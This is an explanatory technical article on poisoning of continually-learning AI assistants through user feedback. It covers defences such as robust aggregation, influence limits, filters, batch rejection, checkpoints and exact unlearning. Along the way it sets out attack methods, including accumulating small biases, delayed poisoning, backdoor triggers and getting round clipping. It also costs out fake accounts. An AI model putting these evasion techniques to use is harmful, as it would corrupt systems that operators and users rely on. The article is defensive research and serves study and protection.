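Hu and Duan choose the matrices D¹_t and D²_t to cancel the influence of w_{t−2}, and therefore of everything before it. If the score rises well above its recent average, the system discards both updates and returns to w_{t−2}, because the score doesn't show which of the two batches was poisoned. In tests on image classifiers, they poisoned 10 of 100 batches at random, and the check caught every attack. On one of the two data sets, test accuracy looked stable throughout, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed the attacks.

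The guarantee is that the final error shrinks at least as fast as K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned updates and T is the total number of updates. To keep the same guarantee with twice as many poisoned updates, the operator needs four times as many updates in total. The proof assumes a linear model with squared error, sufficiently informative data, an attacker who changes only the labels, and a correct answer that never changes. The last assumption is a serious limit for an assistant, because a sudden honest change between two days also raises the score. The check can distinguish a new attack from recovery after an old one, but not from a sudden honest change.

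Comparing neighbouring days also works poorly against the hypothetical attacker, because a steady attack would mainly show up on day 31, when it starts, and on day 61, after it stops. In between, each poisoned day looks much like the one before. If the attacker supplies only 2% of the ratings, even those two changes might be too small to distinguish from normal daily variation.

### Small biases that add up

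An attacker can choose a bias small enough to hide in the noise and repeat it in every update. Random noise partly cancels out, so its typical total after n updates is √n times the noise of one update, while a constant bias grows in proportion to n. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations per update adds up to 10 standard deviations after 100 updates, which equals the accumulated noise (√100 = 10), and to twice the noise after 400. The 30 days of the invented attack would be too short for this bias, which would reach 3 standard deviations against 5.5 for the noise. A bias of 0.5 would reach 15, though no single day would look unusual.

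Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, analysed this kind of attack on training shared by many computers, called workers. Each worker proposes a change to the weights based on its own data, and a server combines the proposals. A worker is roughly comparable to an account that submits ratings. A server that distrusts some workers can use robust averaging, such as taking the median proposal or dropping the highest and lowest values. This works against extreme proposals, but malicious proposals inside the honest range still get through and shift the result slightly each time.

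They prove that this weakness affects every method that ignores which worker sent which proposal in earlier rounds. For some problems, the expected error stays at or above a level proportional to δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. Here δ is the share of malicious workers, σ² is the variance of the honest noise, and μ measures how sharply the loss rises away from the best weights. Within one round, a slight lean in the proposals could easily be due to chance, and only each worker's history shows that the same workers lean the same way every time.

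Their remedy is worker momentum, a running average for each worker:

m_{i,t} = (1 − β) g_{i,t} + β m_{i,t−1}

In this formula, g_{i,t} is worker i's new proposal and m_{i,t} is the average that the server uses instead. With β = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 proposals, which cuts the standard deviation of the honest noise to about a tenth. A constant bias of 0.1 doesn't shrink, so it is now about as large as the noise and much easier to limit. Karimireddy and colleagues combined this averaging, called momentum, with centred clipping, which caps how far each worker's average can pull the result away from the previous round's. In tests with 25 workers, some of them malicious, this method performed nearly as well as training without an attack. But *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) redesigned two known attacks to get around the clipping.

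Momentum is less suited to user feedback. Each account in the example gives one rating a day, so even by day 60 the operator has only 30 ratings from each malicious account to average. The theory also assumes that honest workers differ only by chance, but honest users have lasting preferences. A programmer who always votes for short answers has a steady bias, as a malicious account does.

### Damage that arrives late

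A sudden fall in quality can result from poisoning in earlier updates, so an operator who suspects only the latest one may miss the cause. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*. They first trained an image classifier normally for 20,000 updates. For the next 1,000, they slightly altered the training images so that accuracy stayed within its usual range while the classifier became more sensitive to one particular later batch. A single update on that batch then cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. The batch was clean, so inspecting it would have revealed nothing wrong. Without the long preparation, one poisoned batch lowered accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

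Unlike that attacker, a user with a rating button can't read the model's weights or edit its training images. A sudden collapse of this kind is therefore unlikely in the invented example, and a backdoor would be a more likely cause of late damage.

Delay also spoils the evidence an operator would use to notice the attack. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses fraud detection systems, where the correct label for a transaction may arrive late. Poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone detects it, and the labels that would normally reveal the model's mistakes are also corrupted. Similarly, if the assistant's operator on day 61 treated the previous 30 days as normal, every one of those days would include the attacker's ratings.

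### Honest users who push the same way

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns continually from its users. CodeBot passes its safety tests, which include refusing to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals. One says they are a security professional who needs the code for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points). Many such users are telling the truth, and many who type "ignore previous instructions" are just annoyed developers. If the updates reward user satisfaction, CodeBot learns that people who object are usually legitimate. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

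An attacker who wanted CodeBot to help with break-ins could send the same objections and ratings as honest users. Even if the operator removed everything the attacker sent, the honest feedback would still gradually make CodeBot refuse less often.

Researchers have seen ordinary training weaken models' safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that training on 10 hostile examples can compromise a model's safety training, and that training on Alpaca and Dolly, two harmless sets of instructions and answers, also weakens it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that fine-tuning erodes safeguards even when users aren't malicious. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage compounds when developers fine-tune a model on one subject after another, and that existing defences deal with only a single round of fine-tuning.

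Politeness can have a similar effect. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) trained small language models every night on the attempts that seemed to satisfy simulated users. A separate model read each user's reaction and decided whether the attempt had gone well. In a shopping test, one version of this reader mistook polite thanks for success, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed after the first night's training. In a customer service test, an improved version read the reactions correctly, but the customers couldn't see whether the assistant had done the job, so 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that a customer had thanked it for.

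Across 97 two-week runs of the shopping test, models whose training included a larger share of failures ended up doing worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The runs used simulated users and very small models, so the rates may not carry over to a commercial assistant. But an attacker who deliberately thanks a model for bad work leaves the same record as a polite customer who doesn't know the work is bad.

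### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that backdoors are hard to recognise because their triggers can resemble features of ordinary data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large image collection and left the labels correct, so every poisoned example was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat. A classifier trained on the collection tended to label other things as cats when they had a hat on. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on untampered data label it "tennis ball", which makes the ball a backdoor trigger by most definitions.

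"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" concludes that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that nobody can separate malicious features from natural ones without assuming something about the data or the attack. Existing defences all make such assumptions. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal representations. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can design an attack that violates it.

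Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature among those that occur in equally many examples. They define strength as:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature after training on k of them. A strong feature is thus one for which a single extra example changes the model a lot. To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers on random halves of the data. In one test with 1.5% of the data poisoned, they removed the tenth of the training set with the highest scores and trained again. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from about 20% to 85%, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points.

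The assumption failed in one of the eight settings, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Even a random half of that data contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The method worked again with smaller random subsets.

No operator could train a large language model 100,000 times, but the assumption that poison produces the strongest features is a bigger problem for a system that learns from feedback. When a programming library renames a command, a few corrections from honest users should quickly change the model's answers. That makes the new name a strong feature too, so a defence that removes the strongest features could delete the updates users most need.

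### Evidence from outside the feedback

These results are less discouraging for an operator who knows more than the content of the feedback. Khaddaj and colleagues show that a defender has to make some assumption, and records of where feedback came from can justify one. In Hu and Duan's proof, an attack and a real change of mind produce identical data, but the data may come from different people in each case. If the whole shift comes from 200 accounts registered in the same week, and everyone else rates as before, a general change in taste is an unlikely explanation.

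The momentum defence also needs links between accounts. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the malicious workers could change each round, their lower bound would apply to every algorithm, including their own. They suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. This makes it harder to keep replacing accounts, but a patient attacker could still prepare or buy accounts with no visible connection.

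Trusted data gives the operator something to compare with the stream. Reviewers paid by the operator could rate a random sample of the same answers, and a gap between their ratings and the users' would be a reason to investigate. But a gap alone doesn't prove an attack, because the reviewers' tastes may differ from the users'. Trusted data also had mixed results in Hu and Duan's experiments. A method that rehearsed clean stored examples did better than an undefended penalty-based method under rare attacks, but much worse under frequent ones.

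None of this evidence would help with CodeBot, because its users are honest about who they are and what they want. Its operator would have to decide which refusals to keep no matter how many users object.

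## Choosing which feedback to learn from

An operator can refuse feedback before training on it, which is much easier than removing its influence from the weights later. The operator can limit who contributes, give some accounts less weight, drop individual ratings, or refuse a whole batch. Each choice also shuts out honest users, because the operator can't always tell from the content of feedback whether it is an attack or a real change in what people want.

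### Who may contribute

The strictest policy is to ignore users' feedback and pay reviewers instead. Meta made an early comparison of the two sources with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes Meta's plan to keep retraining the bot on its conversations in large batches. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to predict whether people would judge a message good. A classifier trained on 94,428 thumbs up and down from users was right 80.7% of the time, and one trained on 22,928 judgements by paid crowdworkers was right 88.8% of the time. Crowdworkers also labelled the test data, which favours the second classifier, but that classifier had less than a quarter as many training labels. Adding a cleaned version of the users' feedback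 to the paid judgements raised accuracy only to 89.2%.

Reviewers can judge whether a chatbot's reply makes sense, but they are less able to judge whether a code edit worked in a programmer's own project. An operator who relies on them therefore loses much of the benefit of learning from live use.

A milder policy is to accept feedback only from accounts with a verified phone number. This stops someone from creating thousands of accounts for free, but verification is cheap to fake. In the year to July 2025, the average price of a fake text-message verification was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge. The 200 accounts in the invented example would cost about $52 in the US and $986 in Japan. Accepting feedback only from paying customers would raise the price to $4,000 for 200 subscriptions at $20 a month, but the operator would no longer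 hear from free users.

Operators may also want to exclude accounts that appear to act together. This would catch careless attackers, but it could also exclude honest users who coordinate. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni et al., 2026) describes users of recommendation systems who organise their likes and reviews to promote relevant content or limit harmful material. Similarly, a group of disabled users who all voted down inaccessible code would look much like a group of fake accounts.

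### How much each account counts

A cap on ratings per account prevents one person from outvoting everyone else through a single account. A cap of one rating a day wouldn't hinder the attacker in the example, whose accounts each rate only once a day. A cap of one a month would cut the attack from 6,000 poisoned ratings to 200, unless the attacker obtained 6,000 accounts, which would cost about $1,560 in US verifications. The monthly cap would also reduce the influence of people who use the assistant all day and probably know its faults best.

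An operator can also give less weight to sources it has no reason to trust. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested this on an AI agent's stored memories rather than on the model's parameters. Fabricated memories made up 1.2% of the store and cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. In a further test, where the untrusted memories included many honest ones, giving them all less weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. About 94% of the memories given less weight were harmless, and part of the gain came from suppressing honest but irrelevant ones. An operator that treated new accounts this way would lose useful feedback.

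Clipping and trimmed means limit the change that each account can make to the weights. If g_i is the change that account i's feedback calls for, clipping replaces it with:

g_i · min(1, C / ‖g_i‖)

Clipping shortens any proposed change longer than C to length C and leaves the others alone. For each weight, a trimmed mean discards the k highest and k lowest changes proposed by the accounts and averages the rest. Suppose 98 accounts propose raising a weight by 1 and two propose lowering it by 49. The ordinary average is (98 − 98)/100 = 0, so two accounts cancel out all the others. Clipping at C = 2 gives (98 − 4)/100 = 0.94, and a trimmed mean with k = 2 gives 1.

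An attacker who spreads modest changes over many accounts can avoid both defences, since trimming removes at most k accounts in each direction.

Trimming can also discard all the feedback from a small group of honest users. Suppose two of the 100 accounts write in Welsh and some weights matter only for Welsh. The other 98 propose no change to those weights, so the Welsh speakers' proposals are the most extreme and trimming at k = 2 discards them every time. This problem is familiar in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods that try to avoid rejecting honest participants whose data differ from everyone else's. It also proposes a method that looks for inconsistencies among groups of participants and uses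 past checkpoints. In tests with language models, this method improved accuracy by 1.21% over existing defences, which is at best a small advance.

### Earning influence

Caps and clipping treat a new account and a proven one alike. In 2008, Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, described a way for accounts to earn influence. Their influence limiter is for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how much a person will like an item. The system records how much each rating changes the prediction for a particular user. When that user later rates the item, the system can calculate whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. It then limits the account's influence on the next item:

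largest possible harm ≤ net good done so far + c/n

Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it will tolerate. An account that has never improved a prediction can do at most c/n damage, so n such accounts can do at most n · c/n = c. An attacker can gain more influence by rating honestly first, but the damage an account then does can exceed its earlier improvements by at most c/n.

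The limiter also discards much of what honest newcomers contribute. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), and that no system with the same protection can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. It takes many ratings to tell an informed newcomer from a lucky random guesser, so a system that limits the guesser's influence must also limit the newcomer's.

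The term log₂(n/c) grows slowly with n. With c = 1, preparing for 6,000 fake accounts instead of 200 raises it by about two thirds, from roughly 7.6 to 12.6. But no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to discard everything honest raters contribute. Even with a modest n, someone who rates three times a year may never earn the full influence that a daily rater soon gains.

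The limiter would be difficult to use for an assistant because usually only one person rates a particular answer, whereas many people rate the same film. The operator would therefore need trusted reviewers to check a sample. An attacker could also gain influence by rating answers to ordinary questions, then use it to plant a backdoor, whose harm wouldn't appear in the reviewers' sample. Resnick and Sami's guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, and they leave its effects on later predictions to future work.

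*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user while allowing honest groups with incompatible tastes to coexist. It is designed for people deciding whether to deal with one another, so groups that disagree can separate, which isn't possible when everyone shares one set of model weights.

### Testing each item's effect

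An operator can measure what each piece of feedback does to the model instead of judging the accounts that send it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tried this on SpamBayes, a filter that learned from the words in users' email. The attacker sent spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. When such messages made up 1% of the training data, one version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email.

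Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact, checks each new message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing email.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the test messages.
4. Repeat this with five random draws, and reject the new message if the average harm is large.

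The defence caught every message from these broad attacks and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, each attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails, while each ordinary spam message made it misjudge at most 4.4 more.

The defense failed against a targeted attack in which a dishonest contractor sends spam containing the names of rival companies and their products, so that the filter will later hide the rivals' bids. The test messages don't include those bids, so training on the spam appears harmless. A backdoor would also go undetected, because the operator doesn't know the trigger and so can't include it in the test.

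The method also needs at least five extra training runs for each item, or 50,000 a day for the assistant in the example. That is manageable for a program that counts words in 20 emails, but not for a large language model. One rating also changes such a model so little that random variation would probably hide the effect, and an attacker with many accounts can divide the harm into pieces too small to measure. The method is most likely to reject honest feedback when users report something new, because their corrections will seem to make the assistant worse on a test that still uses the old answer.

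### Scoring people as well as messages

Looking at everything a person has submitted can reveal a pattern that no single item shows. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* with a benchmark called SafetyMix. Each user labels about ten short messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from about 200 of these labels. Half the users are helpers, who label correctly, and half are trolls. The standard troll deliberately mislabels 80% of their messages.

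To find false labels, Ju and colleagues divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They could then remove each label that disagreed with the prediction, remove everything from users who disagreed too often, or combine the two. A softer method scores each label x:

score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g(x)

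Here f(x) is the probability the model gives to the user's label, g(x) is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between f and g. The method removes labels with low scores. With α = 0.5, a label with f = 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.4 if they average 0.2.

The table gives the final classifier's error rate on clean test messages. "Gaslight" trolls send only subtly worded unsafe messages and label them all safe.

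| Method | Helpers only | Half standard trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove single labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove some users, then single labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all false labels (ideal) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two kinds of removal worked best against standard trolls, probably because even trolls give some correct labels that are worth keeping. The combination found 83% of the false labels, but almost half of what it removed was good. Against gaslight trolls, every kind of removal was worse than removing nothing. This failure matters here because an attacker with one narrow aim also sends consistent feedback, with no correct examples on the same subject to contradict it.

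Ju and colleagues also tested the method on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Considering a person's other messages helped identify messages that crowdworkers considered bad. This shows that the method can find rude or useless messages in real conversations. But the messages had no user ratings, so the test provides little evidence about dishonest feedback.

The results were weaker in the follow-up with real ratings. When Xu and colleagues removed users whose thumbs up and down disagreed too often with a model's predictions, their classifier's accuracy rose only from 80.7% to 82.0%. They also found that people who misbehave in conversation often rate honestly. In conversations with many offensive messages, crowdworkers agreed with 80.9% of users' likes, compared with 91.7% in other conversations. Ignoring everyone who swore at the chatbot would therefore discard a lot of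 sound feedback. It could also miss later attacks, such as the one by Hillel and colleagues, which don't require offensive messages.

Scoring people has two further weaknesses in the invented example. First, it needs a history of each person's ratings. At one rating a day, the 200 fake accounts would take ten days to build histories as long as those in SafetyMix, and by then they would have added 2,000 poisoned ratings to the training data. Second, it compares each person with a model that has learned from everyone. On an obscure subject the fake accounts may be the majority, so the model would learn their view and the method would remove the honest experts who disagree.

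### Refusing a whole batch

A batch can be harmful even when each item in it looks acceptable. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that learn a few classes per task and keep no old examples. The attacker controls the data for one task but can't see the model or any other task.

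In one experiment, the classifier learned ten classes in five pairs, and the attacker blurred all the training pictures of one class in the third pair but left the labels correct. The classifier apparently learned to rely on the blur, which reduced its accuracy on the other pairs as well. At the end of training, accuracy was 43.8% on the earlier classes, compared with 62.3% without the attack, and 50.2% on the later ones, compared with 63.9%. The same blur did not harm the other classes when the classifier learned all ten together.

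The operator can't rely on ordinary validation to detect this attack. In continual learning, the validation examples usually come from the same new batch, so they are blurred too and the classifier does reasonably well on them. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a checkpoint before each task, testing the model after training, and, if the test suggests poisoning, restoring the checkpoint and moving on to the next task.

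The test runs the task's data through the model before and after training, measures how far the average internal signals have moved in each layer, and keeps a running total of these distances across the layers. The total tends to rise more steeply after training on poisoned data, so the test rejects any task whose slope exceeds a threshold set on an early task that the operator assumes is clean. With a simple choice of threshold, the test caught 80% of attacks that blurred every class in a task and 60% of those that blurred half of them. It wrongly rejected 2.2% of clean tasks.

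This attack would be hard to use against the assistant. It worked well only when the attacker corrupted nearly all the pictures in the affected classes, and the 200 accounts supply only 2% of each day's ratings. The threat would be more realistic if the operator trained on feedback from one subject or one customer at a time, because an attacker might then supply most of a batch.

Refusing whole batches also discards many ordinary ratings when only a small share are poisoned. Even correctly refusing the batches from all 30 poisoned days would discard 294,000 ordinary ratings to stop 6,000 poisoned ones. With a false alarm rate of 2.2%, the operator would lose about another 13,000 ordinary ratings over the 60 clean days. False alarms are most likely when users' needs really do change, such as the day after a major software release.

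An attacker with many accounts can spread poisoned feedback thinly enough for every batch to pass screening. An attacker who only wants to stop the assistant from improving could send obviously poisoned feedback every day, so that the operator refuses every update.

### What a good filter lets through

Dropping individual ratings wastes far less. Suppose the operator in the example has a filter that catches 95% of poisoned ratings and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. This assumption is generous, given how much good data the best SafetyMix method removed.

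| Period | Poisoned ratings flagged | Poisoned ratings let through | Ordinary ratings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack day | 190 | 10 | 98 |
| One clean day | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 90 days | 5,700 | 300 | 8,940 |

About 61% of the ratings the filter flags over the 90 days are ordinary. The filter rarely flags an ordinary rating by mistake, but ordinary ratings outnumber poisoned ones 149 to 1. Losing 1% of ordinary feedback would hardly matter if the mistakes were spread evenly across users. But the filter could reach the same total by rejecting every rating in a language that accounts for 1% of ordinary feedback. The operator should therefore check the error rate for separate groups of users as well as the overall rate.

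The 300 poisoned ratings that get through may still be enough for an attack, since 100 poisoned examples had a measurable effect in multiple-choice tests by Hillel and colleagues. To let fewer than 100 through, the filter would have to catch more than 98.3% of the poisoned ratings. The 300 ratings could plausibly make the assistant somewhat more likely to write insecure code, but probably would not make it state an invented fact unprompted.

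The filter does make a larger attack more expensive. The attacker would need 4,000 accounts to get 200 poisoned ratings a day past it. Verifying them at US prices would cost only about $1,040, but the operator would probably notice receiving 13,800 ratings a day instead of 10,000.

These estimates go well beyond the experiments. Hillel and colleagues trained on fixed sets of examples, but the 300 survivors would arrive ten at a time over 30 updates. Ordinary feedback might weaken the effect between updates, or the daily updates might compound it. Ju and colleagues also left open whether a filter's errors build up when a model learns repeatedly from its users.

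The malicious ratings that passed the filter would also be the ones that looked most like ordinary feedback, which might make them weaker. But an attacker who noticed which ratings seemed to work could send more like them. If the operator retrained the filter on feedback it had already accepted, the filter would learn to treat the malicious ratings it had missed as normal, and similar ones would pass more easily.

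## Keeping records that make an update reversible

Even a good filter could let about 300 poisoned ratings into the invented assistant's training, so the operator also needs a way to undo an update. On day 90, the operator can undo only what its earlier records allow, and it can't go back and record which account sent a rating or the order in which training used the ratings.

### What each repair needs

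| Repair | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Rollback | The weights from an earlier checkpoint |
| Rollback followed by more training | The same weights, with the optimiser state from the same moment |
| Rerun | A clean checkpoint with its optimiser state, and every later prompt, answer and rating, with the batch order, random seeds and learning rates |
| Approximate unlearning | The current weights, the forget set and at least a sample of the retain set |
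| Any repair that removes some accounts' feedback and keeps the rest | The account behind each rating |

The optimiser turns gradients into changes to the weights. Common optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients and use them to set the next step. If an operator restored the weights from day 30 but kept the averages from day 90, gradients from the discarded updates would still influence the next update.

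Batch order matters because each update starts from the weights the last one left. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated robots that learned from several people's corrections in turn, then tried to remove one person's influence. For each training session, they logged who gave the corrections and when, the corrections themselves, what the robot had been about to do, the random seed, the number of training steps and a checkpoint from before the update. When people had corrected the robot by taking over its controls, repeating the other sessions in their original order produced the same robot, to within training noise, as if that person had never corrected it, but repeating them in a shuffled order did not.

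The operator should also record which version of the model wrote each answer, and how probable that answer was under that version. Users rate an answer from one version, and rerunning the training produces different versions. The date alone doesn't identify the version if the operator releases several checkpoints a day, as Cursor did with Composer.

Records of who contributed what also make approximate unlearning less harmful. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a tool that tracks the author of each training record. In tests on a small language model, unlearning exactly one author's records caused about as much forgetting as unlearning a random set of the same size, but did less damage to the model's other knowledge. A random set is a weak comparison, but it is roughly what an operator without account records would have.

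### A log that reproduces the weights exactly

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) presents a system that logs enough detail to repeat a training run bit for bit. For each small batch, the log records which examples it contains and their order, the random seed, the learning rate and the step at which the optimiser changes the weights. To remove some examples, the system restores the last checkpoint from before their first use and repeats the run. It replaces each removed example with a dummy that has zero weight in the loss, so every other example keeps its place. The loss has to be a sum, because with an average, removing one example would change the weight of all the others in its batch.

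In the largest test, the system removed a random 5% of the examples from a training run on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. The repaired model was compared with a separate run from the same checkpoint that gave those examples zero weight. All 2,775,208,960 parameters and the optimiser state matched exactly. The log took up 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for one checkpoint. At the same rate per example, a log of the assistant's 900,000 ratings would take up about 180 MB, not counting the text of the prompts and answers.

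An operator can also test such a log before any attack by repeating a past update with nothing removed. The result should match the saved weights exactly, and any difference means the log is missing something.

These tests used one GPU and a fixed set of software versions. Large models train on many GPUs, where differences in the order of additions can change the result, and *Unlearning at Scale* makes no claim about that case. The method also needs the log from the start, so it can't help with a model already in service without one.

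The repair was no faster than the original training, taking 3,136 seconds against 3,183. If m removed examples are scattered at random through a run, the first of them comes on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so the share of the run to repeat is:

share to repeat ≈ m / (m + 1)

Removing one example means repeating half the run on average, and removing 20 means repeating 95%. An attack with a definite start is easier to repair. In the invented example, all 6,000 poisoned ratings come after day 30, so the operator repeats 60 of the 90 updates, or two thirds, no matter how many ratings it removes.

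### How far apart to save checkpoints

With a complete log, checkpoints only save time. Pathak and Krishna point out that replaying the log from the original model gives the same result as replaying it from a later checkpoint. But if the operator can't reproduce training exactly, a checkpoint is its only true copy of the earlier model.

Suppose the operator saves a checkpoint of size s after every k updates. After T updates, the checkpoints use about (T/k) · s of storage. If an attack starts at a random time, the rerun includes between 0 and k − 1 extra updates, or (k − 1)/2 on average. The table applies these formulas to the invented example, assuming 11.1 GB checkpoints and a saved copy of the starting model.

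| Checkpoint after every | Storage by day 90 | Last clean checkpoint | Updates to rerun | Ordinary ratings lost in a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 999 GB | Day 30 | 60 | 594,000 |
| 7 updates | 133 GB | Day 28 | 62 | 614,000 |
| 20 updates | 44 GB | Day 20 | 70 | 694,000 |
| None | 0 GB | Starting model | 90 | 894,000 |

Weekly checkpoints cut storage by 87% and add only two updates to the rerun. Deleting old checkpoints is riskier than spacing them out. An operator that kept only the last 30 daily checkpoints would have those from days 61 to 90 when it noticed the attack, and all of them would contain the attacker's influence. A sensible compromise is to keep daily checkpoints for recent weeks and weekly or monthly ones for as long as an attack could plausibly go unnoticed.

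### SISA training

An operator can also arrange training so that each example affects only part of the system. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed the best-known method, SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into S parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between models.
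3. Divide each shard into R slices. Train its model on the first slice and save the weights, then train on the first two slices together and save again, and so on until the model has used all the slices.
4. To classify a new input, run all S models and take the most common answer.
5. To delete an example, find its shard and slice, restore that model's weights from just before the slice, and retrain from there without the example.

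Retraining one model uses only 1/S of the data. In the best case, the example is in the last slice, and the operator repeats only the final stage of that model's training. The greatest possible speed-up for one deletion is then:

(R + 1) · S / 2

With 20 shards and 50 slices, this comes to 510. The measured gains were far smaller, because several deletions usually affect several shards and many fall in early slices. SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight deletions from a data set of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. It lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on each. On ImageNet, a large, varied image collection, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions and lost 19.45 points of accuracy, since each model learned from a twentieth of the images. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced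 the loss to about two points. An assistant also starts from a trained model, so its loss might be small too.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy requests and set poisoning aside, on the grounds that their guarantee is stricter than a defence against poisoning needs. An attack also differs from a few privacy requests in a way that matters for sharding. If the operator in the invented example assigns each account at random to one of ten shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of the 200 malicious accounts is:

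0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about 7 in 10 billion, so all ten models almost certainly need repair and sharding saves no time. With five malicious accounts, about six shards would stay clean on average, but with 30, only 0.4 would. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three deletions per shard.

Slicing by time still helps because the weights saved on day 30 preserve the first 30 days of learning. The operator gets this benefit from ordinary checkpoints, without shards.

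Sharding might work better if the operator grouped accounts by a trait that attackers' accounts tend to share, such as the week of registration. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly group data that people are likely to want deleted. If all 200 accounts fell into one shard of 1,000 ratings a day, they would make up 20% of its data, but only one model would need repair, and the other nine could outvote it in the meantime. An attacker could get around this grouping by registering accounts gradually.

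Voting is also hard to use with language models, because ten models rarely write the same sentence. The operator could average their probabilities for each next word, but would have to run all ten models for every answer.

### Switching off layers in a language model

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) adapts SISA to models with LoRA adapters. Its method, S3T, assigns different layers of the adapter to different slices. The operator first trains the adapter in the model's final layer on slice 1, then freezes it and trains the one below on slices 1 and 2, and continues downwards. If a deletion affects slice 3, the operator switches off the adapters for slice 3 and all later slices. This is immediate and needs no retraining, because the remaining adapters never learned from slice 3.

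A deletion from slice 1 would disable the whole adapter. S3T therefore trains several copies in advance, with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. If slice 1 becomes unusable, the 2341 copy still has layers trained on slices 2, 3 and 4. One copy per slice is enough to postpone a full retraining for as long as possible.

In a test on small images, S3T handled 1,000 deletions 2.8 times as fast as SISA and 25 times as fast as full retraining. Its training method also worked on language models. Llama2-13B scored 51.6% on the full MMLU exam with S3T, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was larger for Llama2-7B on a test of truthfulness, where it scored 43.0% with S3T and 46.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

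If the operator in the example split its data into three 30-day slices and trained on them in chronological order, it would have to switch off everything after day 30. A copy trained in the order 3, 1, 2 would lose only the middle slice and keep 600,000 ratings, but the operator couldn't begin training that copy until day 61, when the third slice starts to arrive. S3T therefore suits a developer who retrains periodically on stored feedback better than one who updates a live model every day.

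### Separate adapters for users and groups

*Separable Expert Architecture*, by Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach of Microsoft AI (2026), keeps what the system learns about a person out of the shared weights. Everyone uses the same frozen model and the same four adapters for subjects such as code and security, none of which is trained on users' data. Each user also has a 2 to 5 MB folder containing a small personal adapter, settings that favour certain subject adapters, and vectors that adjust the style of answers. The operator removes a user's influence by deleting their folder.

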